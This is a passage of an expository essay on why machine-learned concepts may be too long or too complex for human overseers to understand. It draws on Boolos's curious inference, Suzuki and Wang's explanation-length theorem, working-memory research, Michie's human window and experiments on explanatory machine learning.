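The philosopher George Boolos gave a more extreme example in "A Curious Inference" (1987), though it is about proofs, not concepts. It uses a function f of two whole numbers that grows very quickly. The value of f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is already 65,536. The inference has five premises. Three define f, and the other two are that the number 1 has a certain property D and that whenever a number has D, so does the next. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

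The conclusion is obviously true, since D passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on through all the whole numbers. First-order logic can generalise about numbers but not about sets of numbers, so a proof in it effectively has to reach f(5, 5) one number at a time. The philosopher Jeffrey Ketland notes that this takes at least as many steps as an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. Second-order logic can also generalise about sets, so a proof can define the set of numbers to which D must apply, and show that applying f to numbers in that set always gives another number in it. *Boolos Curious Inference*, which presents a computer-checked version of this proof, gives its length as a page or two. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) used software to find a short proof automatically after people suggested one or two suitable definitions.

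Bourbaki's number 1 had a short definition in the same language, but Boolos's inference has no short proof in first-order logic, even though its premises and conclusion are first-order sentences that fit on a few lines. Similarly, an overseer might fully understand a claim from a machine that reasons in more general terms than hers, yet have no justification for it that is short enough to read in the terms she knows.

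### Most concepts have no short description

In these examples there was a short version in some language. A simple count shows that this is very unusual.

Suppose the bank records 30 yes/no facts about each payment. There are 2³⁰ combinations of answers, or about 1.07 billion. A concept assigns yes or no to each combination, so we can write it as a column of 1.07 billion yeses and noes. With n facts there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2^(2ⁿ) concepts. For n = 2 there are 16 concepts, but for n = 30 the number of concepts has more than 300 million digits.

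There are fewer than 2ᴺ binary descriptions shorter than N bits, and each can describe only one concept, so fewer than one concept in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than its full column. Almost all of them need about a billion bits, or some 150 million characters of plain text. Choosing another language may change which concepts have short descriptions, but the same limit applies because the number of short strings is the same.

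Aksenov and colleagues prove a similar result about definitions. When only totals matter, a few definitions make everything much shorter, which is how three digits can replace 999 tally marks. But when order matters, as it does in arbitrary sequences, even a fairly large stock of definitions can't shorten some sequences by more than a fixed factor.

A concept a machine has learned is unlikely to be a typical member of this huge collection. The column for a typical concept looks like a series of coin tosses, so knowing a billion of its entries would not help predict the next one. If a detector catches fraud in payments unlike any in its training data, it must be using some regularity, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes shorter description part of his definition of a real pattern, which he takes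 from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Data contain a real pattern if a description takes less space than listing the data and also supports predictions clearly better than chance.

The size of the network also limits how long the description can be. A network with a million 16-bit weights can be described in 16 million bits, plus a program to run it, which is too few to specify a typical concept over 30 facts. But 16 million bits is still more than two million characters, so a concept can be far simpler than most possible concepts and still have a description too long for anyone to use.

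Good performance also doesn't show that the network represents a regularity in its simplest form. Freeborn discusses experiments in which networks that did well on new examples could also fit random labels, which they could only have memorised. He also trained a small network, with about 700 adjustable numbers, on a hilly landscape defined by a one-line formula. The network's version of the landscape consists of many flat pieces joined together, and an exact description of it is much longer than the formula. An overseer could read the formula instead, but she would miss the places where the network departs from it.

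### Short descriptions that take a long time to apply

A description can also be short but require an enormous amount of work. The physicist Charles Bennett's measure of this work is *logical depth*, which is roughly the time a string's shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A record of coin tosses has a long description but little depth, because its shortest program just copies out the record.

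A deep rule for the bank might be "Multiply the card number by itself, keep the middle sixteen digits, repeat this ten million times, and flag the payment if the result is odd." The rule is easy to understand, but even at one round a minute, a clerk would need 19 years to check one payment unless she found a shortcut.

The amount of work can also depend heavily on the method. If the clerk tests for the analyst's fortieth term by following the definitions down from the top each time, she has to look for a refund about a trillion times. If she starts with the first term and writes down her results, she applies the definitions only 820 times. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect such differences because it ignores running time.

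### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang relate the length of an explanation to how well an AI system performs. They argue that four things cannot all hold at once:

- the system works in a complex environment;
- it performs well;
- its explanation is intelligible to people;
- the explanation is completely faithful to what the system does.

Intelligibility is hard to define mathematically, so some researchers use shortness as a substitute, reasoning that people can't understand an explanation too long to read or remember.

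Let x be an input, such as a question, and y the correct output. The system gives y the probability Q(y|x). C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it is given x. The explanation e covers how the system responds to x. It has |e| characters, each of which takes up at most L bits. An explanation counts as completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone wants. Suzuki and Wang prove that

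−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where the logarithms are to base 2 if we measure in bits, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output.

The first term penalizes poor prediction. It is zero if the system gives the correct output a probability of one, and three bits if the probability is one in eight. The next two terms grow with the length of the explanation. Suppose the shortest program for the correct output is 7,000 bits long, and the system gives that output a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. If we ignore the second logarithm and the constant, the explanation must be at least 6,500 bits long, or about 930 characters of seven bits each.

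The proof uses the explanation to encode the output. Each possible output gets a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to that output's probability. A binary fraction that falls within y's segment identifies y. Probable outputs have long segments, so their fractions can be short, and about −log Q(y|x) bits are enough. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the segments and find the output that the fraction stands for. The explanation, the fraction and a fixed decoding program therefore make up a program for y, so their total length is at least that of the shortest program for y. The second logarithm accounts for marking where the explanation ends. Averaging over inputs and outputs gives the same inequality for the environment as a whole.

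Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter. They think rules for governing AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. They also note that anyone who has a model's code and weights already has a completely faithful explanation of it. For a small model with 7 billion weights of eight bits each, that explanation is 56 billion bits long.

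### How much the theorem rules out

The inequality is correct but often gives only a weak lower bound. A program can produce y by containing it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. If a chatbot gives an answer of 3,000 characters, the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than that. The fraud detector's output is a single bit, so for any one payment the theorem requires almost no explanation. "It flags this payment every time" is a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense, because it gives the probability of both possible outputs, but it doesn't give the clerk any reason for the decision.

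In conversation the bound is lower still. There are many good ways to answer a question, and the system can't predict the exact wording because it is partly a matter of chance, so the first term of the inequality is already large. Suzuki and Wang show that if we measure the environment's complexity by its *entropy*, the average unpredictability of the output given the input, the inequality implies nothing about the length of the explanation. The theorem requires a long explanation only if outputs are much more complex than they are unpredictable. They prove that the gap between complexity and unpredictability can be as large as we like, using an artificial environment with one very complicated output that never varies.

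They don't show that real tasks are like this, and they see little hope of ever calculating the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that no short program can do what large language models do, since nobody produced adequate text by computer before these models. This is some evidence, but a short program may exist that nobody has found.

The same proof gives a stronger result for an explanation that has to cover many cases. We can treat a million payments as one long input and the million correct decisions as one long output. If no program shorter than 700,000 bits can produce those decisions from the payment records, and the detector is almost certain to get all of them right, then any completely faithful explanation of the detector needs about 100,000 characters. For a typical concept over 30 facts, including every combination gives the same billion bits as the counting argument.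 But if the correct decisions follow a simple rule, the bound stays low however many payments we include.

An overseer may want to understand one concept inside a system rather than the system's whole behaviour. Suzuki and Wang point out that their result also covers a network's internal states if we count these as part of its output. We can therefore treat a single internal yes/no signal as the output and apply the argument to a million cases. The minimum length of an exact explanation then depends on how regular that signal is, and one signal may be fairly simple even in a very complicated network. If the overseer can accept an explanation that is occasionally wrong, a much shorter one may be enough. Suzuki and Wang leave how much shorter to future work.

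## What people can hold in mind and get through

A short description can still be useless, like the bank rule that has a clerk square a card number repeatedly. Whether a person can use a description depends on how much she must hold in mind at once, how many steps she must carry out, and how much she must read or learn first.

The amount a person has to get through can vary separately from the amount she has to hold in mind. The clerk who squares card numbers only has to look at one number at a time, but she has ten million steps to get through. Similarly, if a printout of six million clauses contains no nested exceptions, she can check each clause, cross it off and forget it. A one-line rule might still overload her if the effect of each of five facts depends on the other four, because she would have to hold all five in mind at once.

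### How many things at once

*Working memory* is the small store of what a person is thinking about at the moment. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) discusses several attempts to measure it. In one experiment, the researcher Hayes read lists aloud at one item per second and asked people to repeat them. They could repeat about nine items when the lists contained only zeros and ones, but only about five when the items came from a set of 1,000 one-syllable English words.

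Miller had expected memory to be limited to a fixed amount of information. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a person who remembers seven digits has stored 23 bits. A word from Hayes's set carries about ten bits, so people should have remembered only two or three words. They remembered five, so Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of *chunks*, familiar patterns that working memory treats as single items, and that the amount of information in each chunk hardly matters. Description length in bits is therefore a poor guide to what a person can hold in mind.

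Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reconsidered the evidence and arrived at a smaller number. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve chunks to most people but only four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, so experimenters can count chunks only if they know how people are grouping the items. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that make grouping difficult, for example by having people repeat a single word while memorising a list. People in these experiments typically hold three to five chunks, about four on average.

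Psychologists still argue about what this number means. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including one that memories fade with time rather than fill a fixed number of places. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a more recent dispute. On the "slots" theory, people store about four items precisely and lose the rest. On the "resource" theory, they can store any number of items, but each extra item makes all of them less precise. Taatgen, in *Dispelling the magic*, objected that a theory of memory should explain limited capacity, which explains nothing by itself. On any of these accounts, an overseer will start making mistakes when she has more than a few unfamiliar things to keep track of.

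A clerk who has memorised a rule may well remember its details but connect them wrongly. She might remember "forty euros" and "nine minutes", for example, but attach them to the wrong clauses. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors with longer lists, but their wrong answers were usually other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. He proposes that working memory limits the temporary links between items, such as which word was in which position.

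Miller also reviewed a separate limit on how finely people can judge a single quality. Listeners identifying tones by number never confused two or three of them, but they often made mistakes with five or more, and their best performance was equivalent to identifying about six pitches perfectly. For brightness, the figure is about five levels. This is a problem for visual explanations. If a map of a network's activity uses twenty shades of grey, a viewer can't reliably name the shade at one spot without a sample to compare it with.

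### Variables that people have to consider together

Suppose payments at night are riskier than payments during the day, but only at shops that are new to the customer. Statisticians call this an *interaction*. To say how the time of day affects the risk, an analyst has to consider two variables together. She has to consider three if the pattern holds only for large amounts, and four if it also depends on whether the customer is abroad.

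In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of interactions between variables. These interactions are hard to split into smaller problems because all the variables matter together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four. With five, people did no better than guessing.

When the University of Queensland (2005) announced the results, it warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task, leave something out and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure. Halford had said in an earlier University of Queensland announcement (1998) that people in this position typically have the knowledge and skills they need, but struggle with the amount of information they have to combine in one decision. An overseer could therefore understand every word of an explanation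 and still be unable to see what it implies.

Halford's limit of four variables differs from Cowan's limit of four chunks. Cowan's list of opposing views includes one, which he attributes partly to Halford, that people have separate limits for storing and processing information.

People can often apply a rule that they can't hold in mind all at once. Five yes/no variables have 32 combinations, so the bank could print a table with 32 rows and the correct decision in each. The clerk would find the right row by checking one variable at a time. She could use the table without noticing how the variables interact, so the limit on variables hinders understanding a concept more than applying it. Each extra variable doubles the table's length, so this works only for a small number of variables.

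Combining variables also helps, but it hides some information. An analyst who thinks in terms of "payments per hour" has replaced two variables, the number of payments and the time they took, with one. Twelve payments per hour could mean two payments in ten minutes or steady use all day, and if that difference matters, she has to separate the variables again.

### The same words in a harder order

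"The manager trained the clerk who flagged the payment that cleared" is easy to read. "The payment that the clerk who the manager trained flagged cleared" uses the same eleven words to report the same events, but most people have to read it several times. In the easy sentence, each person or thing comes just before its verb. In the hard one, the reader has to remember the payment, the clerk and the manager until the three verbs at the end, then match them in reverse order. Three items should fit within Cowan's limit, so the matching may be the harder part, which would agree with Oberauer's account of how people make mistakes.

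Rules can be tangled in the same way. For example, a bank might flag large payments, except at familiar shops, unless it replaced the customer's card this week, except when the customer has rung to confirm. The clerk can untangle this by asking one question at a time:

- Is the payment large? If not, let it through.
- Is the shop familiar? If not, flag the payment.
- Did the bank replace the card this week? If not, let the payment through.
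- Has the customer rung to confirm? If so, let it through, and otherwise flag it.

The list adds a few steps, but she doesn't have to remember any of her earlier answers, because her place in the list records them.

Logical structure also affects how hard a concept is to learn. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologist Jacob Feldman showed people examples of objects inside and outside an artificial category, then tested whether they could sort the objects correctly. He compared 41 logical types of category, all defined by a few yes/no features. Difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the length of the shortest formula that defined the category using "and", "or" and "not".

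Suppose the bank records whether a payment is large or small, whether the shop is new or familiar, and whether it is night or day. There are eight combinations, and each of the following concepts covers four of them.

| Concept | Shortest formula | Features mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Large payments | large | 1 |
| Size and shop "match" | (large and new) or (small and familiar) | 4 |
| An odd number of "large", "new" and "night" are true | (large and ((new and night) or (familiar and day))) or (small and ((new and day) or (familiar and night))) | 10 |

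By Feldman's measure, large payments should be the easiest category to learn and the odd-number category the hardest. Learners know the word "odd", but they still find categories of this kind hard to discover from examples.

Feldman's finding directly links description length to how hard a category is for people to learn. But his categories had only three or four features, so we can't infer from his results how people would cope with a rule with a thousand clauses. His participants also had to discover each category from examples, whereas someone given a written rule only has to follow it.

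### Timing people as they use explanations

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, timed people as they checked a recommendation against a set of rules. They recruited 600 people online and told them that a machine-learning system recommended food or medicines to aliens. They used aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. Each participant saw facts about an alien, the system's recommendation, and the rules that had supposedly produced it, and then judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, and in the experiments on length the rules had up to ten lines.

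Some rules introduced new terms. For example, one line defined an alien as "windy" if it was checking the news or coughing, and a later line used that word. Each new term added about five to eight seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra line added about three and a half seconds, and repeating the conditions once more across the rules added about two.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran a larger version with 900 recruits. A new term again added about six seconds, but an extra line added only about one, and repetition had no clear effect. In both studies the researchers excluded everyone who did badly on the practice questions, which left between 52 and 88 people in each experiment. The results therefore describe people who were reasonably good at the task.

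Both teams found that naming a recurring condition slowed people down, though they had expected it to save time. People were about 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out "checking the news or coughing" wherever it applied. In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, each named condition came up only twice, so using a name saved little text, and readers had to look at another line for the definition. A name would probably help more in a longer text that used it hundreds of times.

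Lage and colleagues also varied the task, asking people in some questions for a suitable recommendation and in others whether a recommendation's suitability would change if one fact about the alien were different. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer on the questions about changes and got more of them wrong. The researchers suspect that people first worked out what the rules recommended and then considered the change. An overseer has similar extra work if she wants to know what would have made the detector let a payment through.

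More complicated explanations had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect from longer rules, new terms or repetition. Narayanan and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with length in the medical version and, unexpectedly, rose slightly with the number of new terms. These results don't show that complexity is harmless, because both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could take longer over the harder questions. When Lage and colleagues tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy was much lower because people guessed as the time ran out. The clerk with two minutes to decide about a payment is in much the same position.

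People make mistakes in very long procedures even without a deadline. Suppose the clerk gets 999 steps right out of every 1,000, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. She will then complete a thousand steps without an error about 37% of the time, and ten thousand about once in 22,000 attempts. Doing every step twice would catch many of the mistakes but double the work.

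### Reading time

Suzuki and Wang base their estimate of reading capacity on an average speed of 238 words per minute for English non-fiction, taken from a 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. At that speed, the clerk can read 476 words in her two minutes. If the clauses in the printout average eight words, she can read about sixty of the six million.

The same speed gives these reading times for some longer texts:

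| Text | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's forty definitions | 800 | under 4 minutes |
| One million labels of 20 words | 20 million | about 1,400 hours |
| Six million clauses of 8 words | 48 million | about 3,400 hours |
| The analyst's fortieth term, with every definition unfolded | 21 trillion | about 167,000 years without a pause |

The first and last texts describe the same concept, but reading the last would take longer than the whole of recorded history.

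The million labels are a more realistic case. Interpretability researchers often try to break a model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that each seem to stand for something, and describe each feature in a line of text. At five seconds a line, someone working forty hours a week would need about 35 weeks to read a million lines. Even if each label were clear, the reader would forget most of them by the end. The labels also leave out how the features affect one another, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs.

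Reading a model's weights is worse. At Suzuki and Wang's rate of 4 billion bits a year, a person would need seven years to read a model with 7 billion four-bit weights, or fourteen years for eight-bit weights. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that someone has packed the weights into ordinary characters and that a person can read the resulting gibberish as fast as prose. Reading the weights as numbers, at one per second without stopping, would take about 220 years.

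No one could memorise them. Suzuki and Wang cite the world record for memorising digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. The four-bit version of the model is about 120,000 times as long as that.

The average of 238 words per minute is also for ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a list of conditions and exceptions. Reading a text once isn't necessarily enough to learn it, so all these times are better treated as minimums.

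### What expertise changes

Experts can seem to escape the limits of working memory when the material is familiar. In the 1970s the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players a chess position from a real game and asked them to reconstruct it. After one look, a master placed about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master lost nearly all of this advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as a chunk.

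Miller describes a simpler demonstration by Sidney Smith, who taught people to translate groups of binary digits into single numbers, so that "101" becomes 5 and "111" becomes 7. After five or ten minutes of study, they could repeat longer strings of binary digits than before, but not as many as Smith had predicted. According to Miller, they were still translating one group when the next arrived, and the translation has to become almost automatic. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about forty binary digits. The new terms in the alien experiments may have slowed people down in a similar way, because a word they first saw a few seconds ago is not yet a chunk.

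Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued in 1995 that experts also learn to use long-term memory as an extension of working memory. As they work, they store information together with cues that let them find it again quickly. Ordinary readers do something similar, which is why a person who answers the phone in the middle of a story can usually pick up where she left off.

Expertise therefore lets a person hold much more in mind. It can also save steps, because an experienced investigator may recognise a kind of fraud at a glance where a beginner has to check a list. But the person has to learn more beforehand, and the expertise doesn't carry over well to other material. In an earlier study by Ericsson, Chase and a colleague, a student practised for more than 200 hours until he could repeat about eighty digits, partly by treating groups of them as running times, but he could still repeat only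 about six letters.

If a machine's concept is built from patterns that people already know, an expert may be able to hold all of it in mind. If the patterns are unfamiliar but keep recurring, an overseer might learn them, given enough time. But if few patterns recur, her experience will not help her much, just as a chess master's experience does not help much when the pieces are scattered at random.

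### What paper changes

Almost no one can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. Schoolchildren can do it on paper, because they only have to think about two digits and a carry at a time and can write the rest down. But they still have to multiply 64 pairs of digits and add up the results. Paper reduces how much they have to hold in mind, but the number of steps stays the same or rises slightly, since they also have to write things down and find them again.

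In the alien experiments, the rules, the facts about the alien and a dictionary of categories were all on the screen, so participants didn't have to memorise anything, yet each new term still added several seconds to their response times. Having the information in view doesn't guarantee that people will see how variables interact, either. Halford's participants had graphs to look at but still did no better than chance with five variables.

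Organising a written rule well can reduce how much of it people have to read. An index by shop and amount might lead the clerk to the sixty clauses that apply to the payment on her screen, which she could just about read in two minutes. The index is less help to an auditor who wants to know whether the rule treats customers fairly, because any clause left unread might treat them unfairly.

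## Descriptions people can understand but not carry out, and the reverse

Applying a rule, as the clerk must, is different from understanding it, as the auditor must. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, studied this difference in the 1970s and 1980s. He used chess endgames because a computer can solve some of them completely and chess players already have many ideas about how to play them.

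### King and queen against king and rook

In the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook, the player with the queen can nearly always force a win, and chess masters normally manage it against human opponents. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed perfect play for both sides and stored it in a table with an entry for every position.

*How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) describes Thompson's method, which works backwards from the end of the game. The computer lists every legal position and writes 0 beside each checkmate. It writes 1 beside every position in which the player to move can give checkmate at once. It writes 2 where every legal move leads to a position marked 1, because the opponent can then give checkmate. It continues until no more positions can be marked. For queen against rook, the highest number is 61, counting both players' moves, so a perfect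 player with the queen never needs more than 31 moves to win. To defend with the rook, the program picks the move that delays defeat the longest.

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, the International Masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day tried many times to win with the queen against this defence and never did. Berliner was a former world correspondence chess champion, and Day was a Canadian champion. Van Emden and Vellino quote Michie's account in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. The two players then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but could get them from neither the program nor Thompson. Michie wrote that the program "has no conceptual interface." Its table had about four million entries, each giving the best move in one position without a reason.

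Other strong players did no better. According to Friedel, the US champion Walter Browne failed to win within 50 moves from one of the two hardest positions, and the world champions Karpov and Kasparov failed in a hurried attempt in a press room. (Friedel dates the table to the early 1980s and counts 1.9 million positions, but Michie was writing about it in 1977.)

Friedel also tells of a 14-year-old guest, Peter Leko, who was sure he could win but lost his chance against the computer. At breakfast the next day, Leko said he had found the strategy, and he proved it by winning with flawless play. He had worked it out in his head, lying in bed in the dark. This is only an anecdote about one very gifted boy, but it suggests that a person can hold a good description of the winning method in mind without a board or notes. The endgame was within human understanding, even though the table was useless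 as an explanation of it.

### Trading memory for calculation

Even a beginner could use Thompson's table to play the endgame perfectly without learning anything about how the endgame works. Printed with 300 entries to a page, the table would fill about 13,000 pages. If the entries were in order, as in a telephone directory, she could find any position by opening the book in the middle, deciding which half to search, and repeating this about 22 times.

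A program at the other extreme contains only the rules of chess and an instruction to try every move, every reply, and so on until the game ends. Any chess player can understand this program and check that it is correct, but nobody could carry it out. If the player with the queen has 20 possible moves each turn and her opponent has 15, there are 300 ways for each to make one move and 27 million ways for each to make three.

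The table needs a lot of memory and little calculation, and the search needs the reverse. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that the search program for the full game of chess would take up about 10,000 bytes. They cite an estimate of 10⁵⁰ legal positions, so a table with ten bytes per position would need 10⁵¹ bytes.

Other programs fall between the table and the search. One way to make them is to start from the table, look for features shared by all the positions that call for the same move, and replace the individual entries with rules about those features. Another is to start from the search and divide the endgame into stages. A chess expert might say that the first goal is to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, and the program then only has to search far enough ahead to reach that goal. On the figures above, a single search 30 moves ahead means considering about 10⁷⁴ lines of play,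 while ten searches of three moves each come to 270 million in total. That is easy for a computer but still far too many for a person, who would also need rules for ignoring bad moves.

Michie's *human window* is the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out. People can understand the bare search, even after an expert has divided it into a reasonable number of stages. They can carry out the table, or a set of rules that replaces it. Van Emden and Vellino argue that for queen against rook, the programs people can understand and the programs they can carry out overlap somewhere in the middle.

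Michie thought that researchers should find out whether a given task has a human window and, if it does, write the program to fit inside it. Making a table smaller doesn't guarantee that it will fit. Researchers used a learning program called ID3 to produce chess endgame *decision trees*, branching series of questions about a position that end in an answer. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that chess experts found the trees hard to understand because they were so complex, even though the researchers had carefully chosen the features that the questions could mention.

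Van Emden and Vellino suggest that economics might lead people to write programs that fall within the window. The cheapest computer able to play the endgame would have to save both memory and calculation, so it would run one of the programs in the middle, with rules or goals that resemble human ideas. But they admit that this works only in an idealised market, because even the cheapest real computers can store the whole table. Programmers therefore have little financial reason to replace the table with something people can follow.

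In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) urged designers to stop prioritizing the most economical use of machinery and instead make a system's workings comprehensible to people. They warned that systems outside the human window would become impossible to control, and their examples included nuclear power stations and military warning systems.

### The Hoogovens steel mill

Michie's main practical example was a mill owned by the Dutch steel company Hoogovens. In such a mill, a hot slab of steel passes through sets of rollers that press it thinner and thinner. Each set has to turn faster than the one before, and a mistake in the speeds can stop the whole line at great expense.

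Human operators controlled the speeds at first. The company thought a computer could do better, since engineers had accurate mathematical models of the process, but the results were still disappointing. The company then kept the computer in charge and asked the operators to supervise it and override it if they suspected something was about to go wrong.

The operators couldn't make sense of how the line behaved under computer control. They were tempted to step in when the computer was controlling the line more accurately than they could. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they were needed.

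We should expect these two mistakes from supervisors who can't tell unusual but correct behaviour from a fault. They can only adjust how often they interfere. If they interfere less, they will spoil fewer good runs but miss more bad ones. More effort or a stricter instruction wouldn't help, because they still wouldn't know which runs were bad.

The evidence is thin. Van Emden and Vellino say they are retelling the case "roughly", from an article that Hedley Voysey wrote for *New Scientist* in 1977, and they give no figures for how often the operators were wrong. The operators may also have lost some of their skill or confidence when they stopped running the line themselves. The computer relied on models that engineers had written down, so there is no sign that it used concepts nobody could express. But the equations would have been little use to an operator watching hot steel go through the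 rollers.

### Putting numbers on the window

Michie's window is hard to measure. Ai and colleagues proposed a version called the *cognitive window*, which sets one limit on the size of a set of rules and another on the work of applying it. They judge an explanation by whether people perform better with it. For example, if people get 60% of new questions right after studying examples alone, and 52% after studying the same examples with an explanation, the explanation's effect is minus eight percentage points, and they call it harmful.

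They tested this with noughts and crosses. A program of theirs called MIPlain learned rules for winning as X, the player who moves first. It used the idea of a *pair*, which is two marks of the same player in a line whose third square is empty. In plain English, the rules are:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, move so that X has two pairs and O has none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives X exactly one pair, and then, after O's reply, a move that sets up the two-move win.

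An earlier program, MIGO, learned to win without using pairs. Its rule for winning in two moves is to find a move after which no reply by O can prevent X from winning next turn. The rule is correct, but the player has to imagine each of O's replies, whereas counting pairs only requires looking at the board.

The first limit concerns how many sets of rules a learner has to choose between. Suppose each clause of a rule follows one of *m* templates, and each template has a slot for the term being defined and up to *j* slots for the terms that define it. If there are *p* terms to choose from, there are at most *m* × *p*^(1+*j*) possible clauses. Ai and colleagues suppose that everyone in a given group can understand up to *n* clauses, which gives the bound

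B = *m*ⁿ × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*)

For their game, *m* is 4, *j* is 2, and *p* is 2, because the basic terms are "move" and "number of pairs". That makes 32 possible clauses. A person who can cope with two clauses chooses among 32², or 1,024, possible sets of rules. With four clauses there are about a million, and with seven about 34 billion.

The second limit concerns the work of applying a rule. Ai and colleagues write Cog(P,q) for the *cognitive cost* of using a program P to answer a query q, which they calculate by adding up the symbols the program writes while working out the answer. In their simplest example, the query is for a legal move from a certain noughts-and-crosses position. The position counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the label "board". The query contains the word "move", the position and a blank for the answer, which adds up to 1 + 10 + 1 = 12. The answer contains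 the word "move", the old position and the new one, which adds up to 1 + 10 + 10 = 21. A final symbol shows that the program has succeeded, bringing the total to 34.

Ai and colleagues conjecture that an explanation will do harm if the number of possible sets of rules exceeds the group's bound, and that it will help only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem with the bare minimum of concepts, as MIGO does. MIPlain's rules take less work than MIGO's for wins in two or three moves, but not for a win in one, where there is nothing to search, so an explanation should not help with one-move wins.

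The measure counts symbols, but working memory holds chunks, so an experienced player might remember a position that scores 10 as a single item. The measure also leaves out the work of counting pairs, so it understates the effort the shortcut takes for someone who has trouble spotting pairs.

### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues first tested the explanations using ordinary noughts and crosses, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found no consistent effect in any group. They think the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and the explanations overwhelmed the children.

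They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The territories correspond exactly to the squares of noughts and crosses, and the winning sets correspond to its lines, but few people would notice.

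Participants learned the rules and the idea of a pair, played a practice game, and took a test of 15 positions. Five were winnable in one move, five in two and five in three. They then trained on nine other positions, choosing between two moves in each and finding out which was right. Half of them also saw words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained why one move worked and the other didn't. Everyone then took a second test with rotated or reflected versions of the first 15 positions.

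The online sample had 90 people. The main analysis excluded those whose first scores were unusually high or low, leaving 58 people, 29 in each condition. The two groups started at about the same level. After training, the group with explanations did better than the other on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and about the same on one-move wins. Its performance on three-move wins fell (p = 0.005), and Ai and colleagues conclude that this explanation was worse than none.

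Another run of the experiment involved 13 students at the University of Bamberg. Only nine had middling first scores, and because of dropouts, just two of those nine were in the group without explanations. The results varied widely and showed no significant effect.

Some participants also had to describe the strategy behind six of their moves. Ai and colleagues picked the moves, most of which were wrong or slow, and graded each description from 0 to 4. This table shows how many descriptions scored 3 or more.

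| Group | Win in one | Win in two | Win in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, without explanations | 9 of 28 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 29 |
| Online, with explanations | 8 of 24 | 2 of 37 | 0 of 29 |
| Students, without explanations | 6 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Students, with explanations | 9 of 12 | 9 of 23 | 0 of 19 |

Nobody described a three-move win well, but the students with explanations had found the right move in 14 of the 19 three-move positions they were asked about. Like the beginner with the chess table, they could often find the right move without being able to explain it.

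The results agree with the conjecture, but they are a weak test of it. Ai and colleagues used the written descriptions to estimate that the online participants could manage about two clauses and the students about four. The rule for winning in three has seven clauses, so they concluded that it was over the limit for both groups. They therefore set the limit using the same experiment that was supposed to test it. With only three rules to compare, many other theories would fit just as well. For example, people may not have had enough time to study the longest explanation. The benefit for two-move wins is also less certain than the harm for three-move wins, because p = 0.028 is no longer significant after the usual correction for three comparisons.

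Even so, the harm is important if it is real, because it means that an explanation that is too long can leave people worse off than no explanation. Ai and colleagues suggest that people learned and applied only part of the rule, which is worse than relying on their own judgement. The clerk at the bank could make the same mistake if she remembered that the detector flags large payments at night but forgot the exceptions.

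### Merging before sorting

If people fail because there are too many possible rules to choose between, teaching them part of the solution first should help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with two related tasks, merging and sorting. Merging combines two ordered lists into one ordered list. Sorting puts a jumbled list in order, and a method called merge sort does this efficiently by merging short lists into longer ones.

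A program needs three clauses to define sorting if it already has a definition of merging, and five if it doesn't. Learning merging also increases the number of available terms from six to eight, so there are more choices for each clause. But the shorter definition still leaves fewer possibilities, because with one choice of term per clause, there are 8³ = 512 with merging and 6⁵ = 7,776 without.

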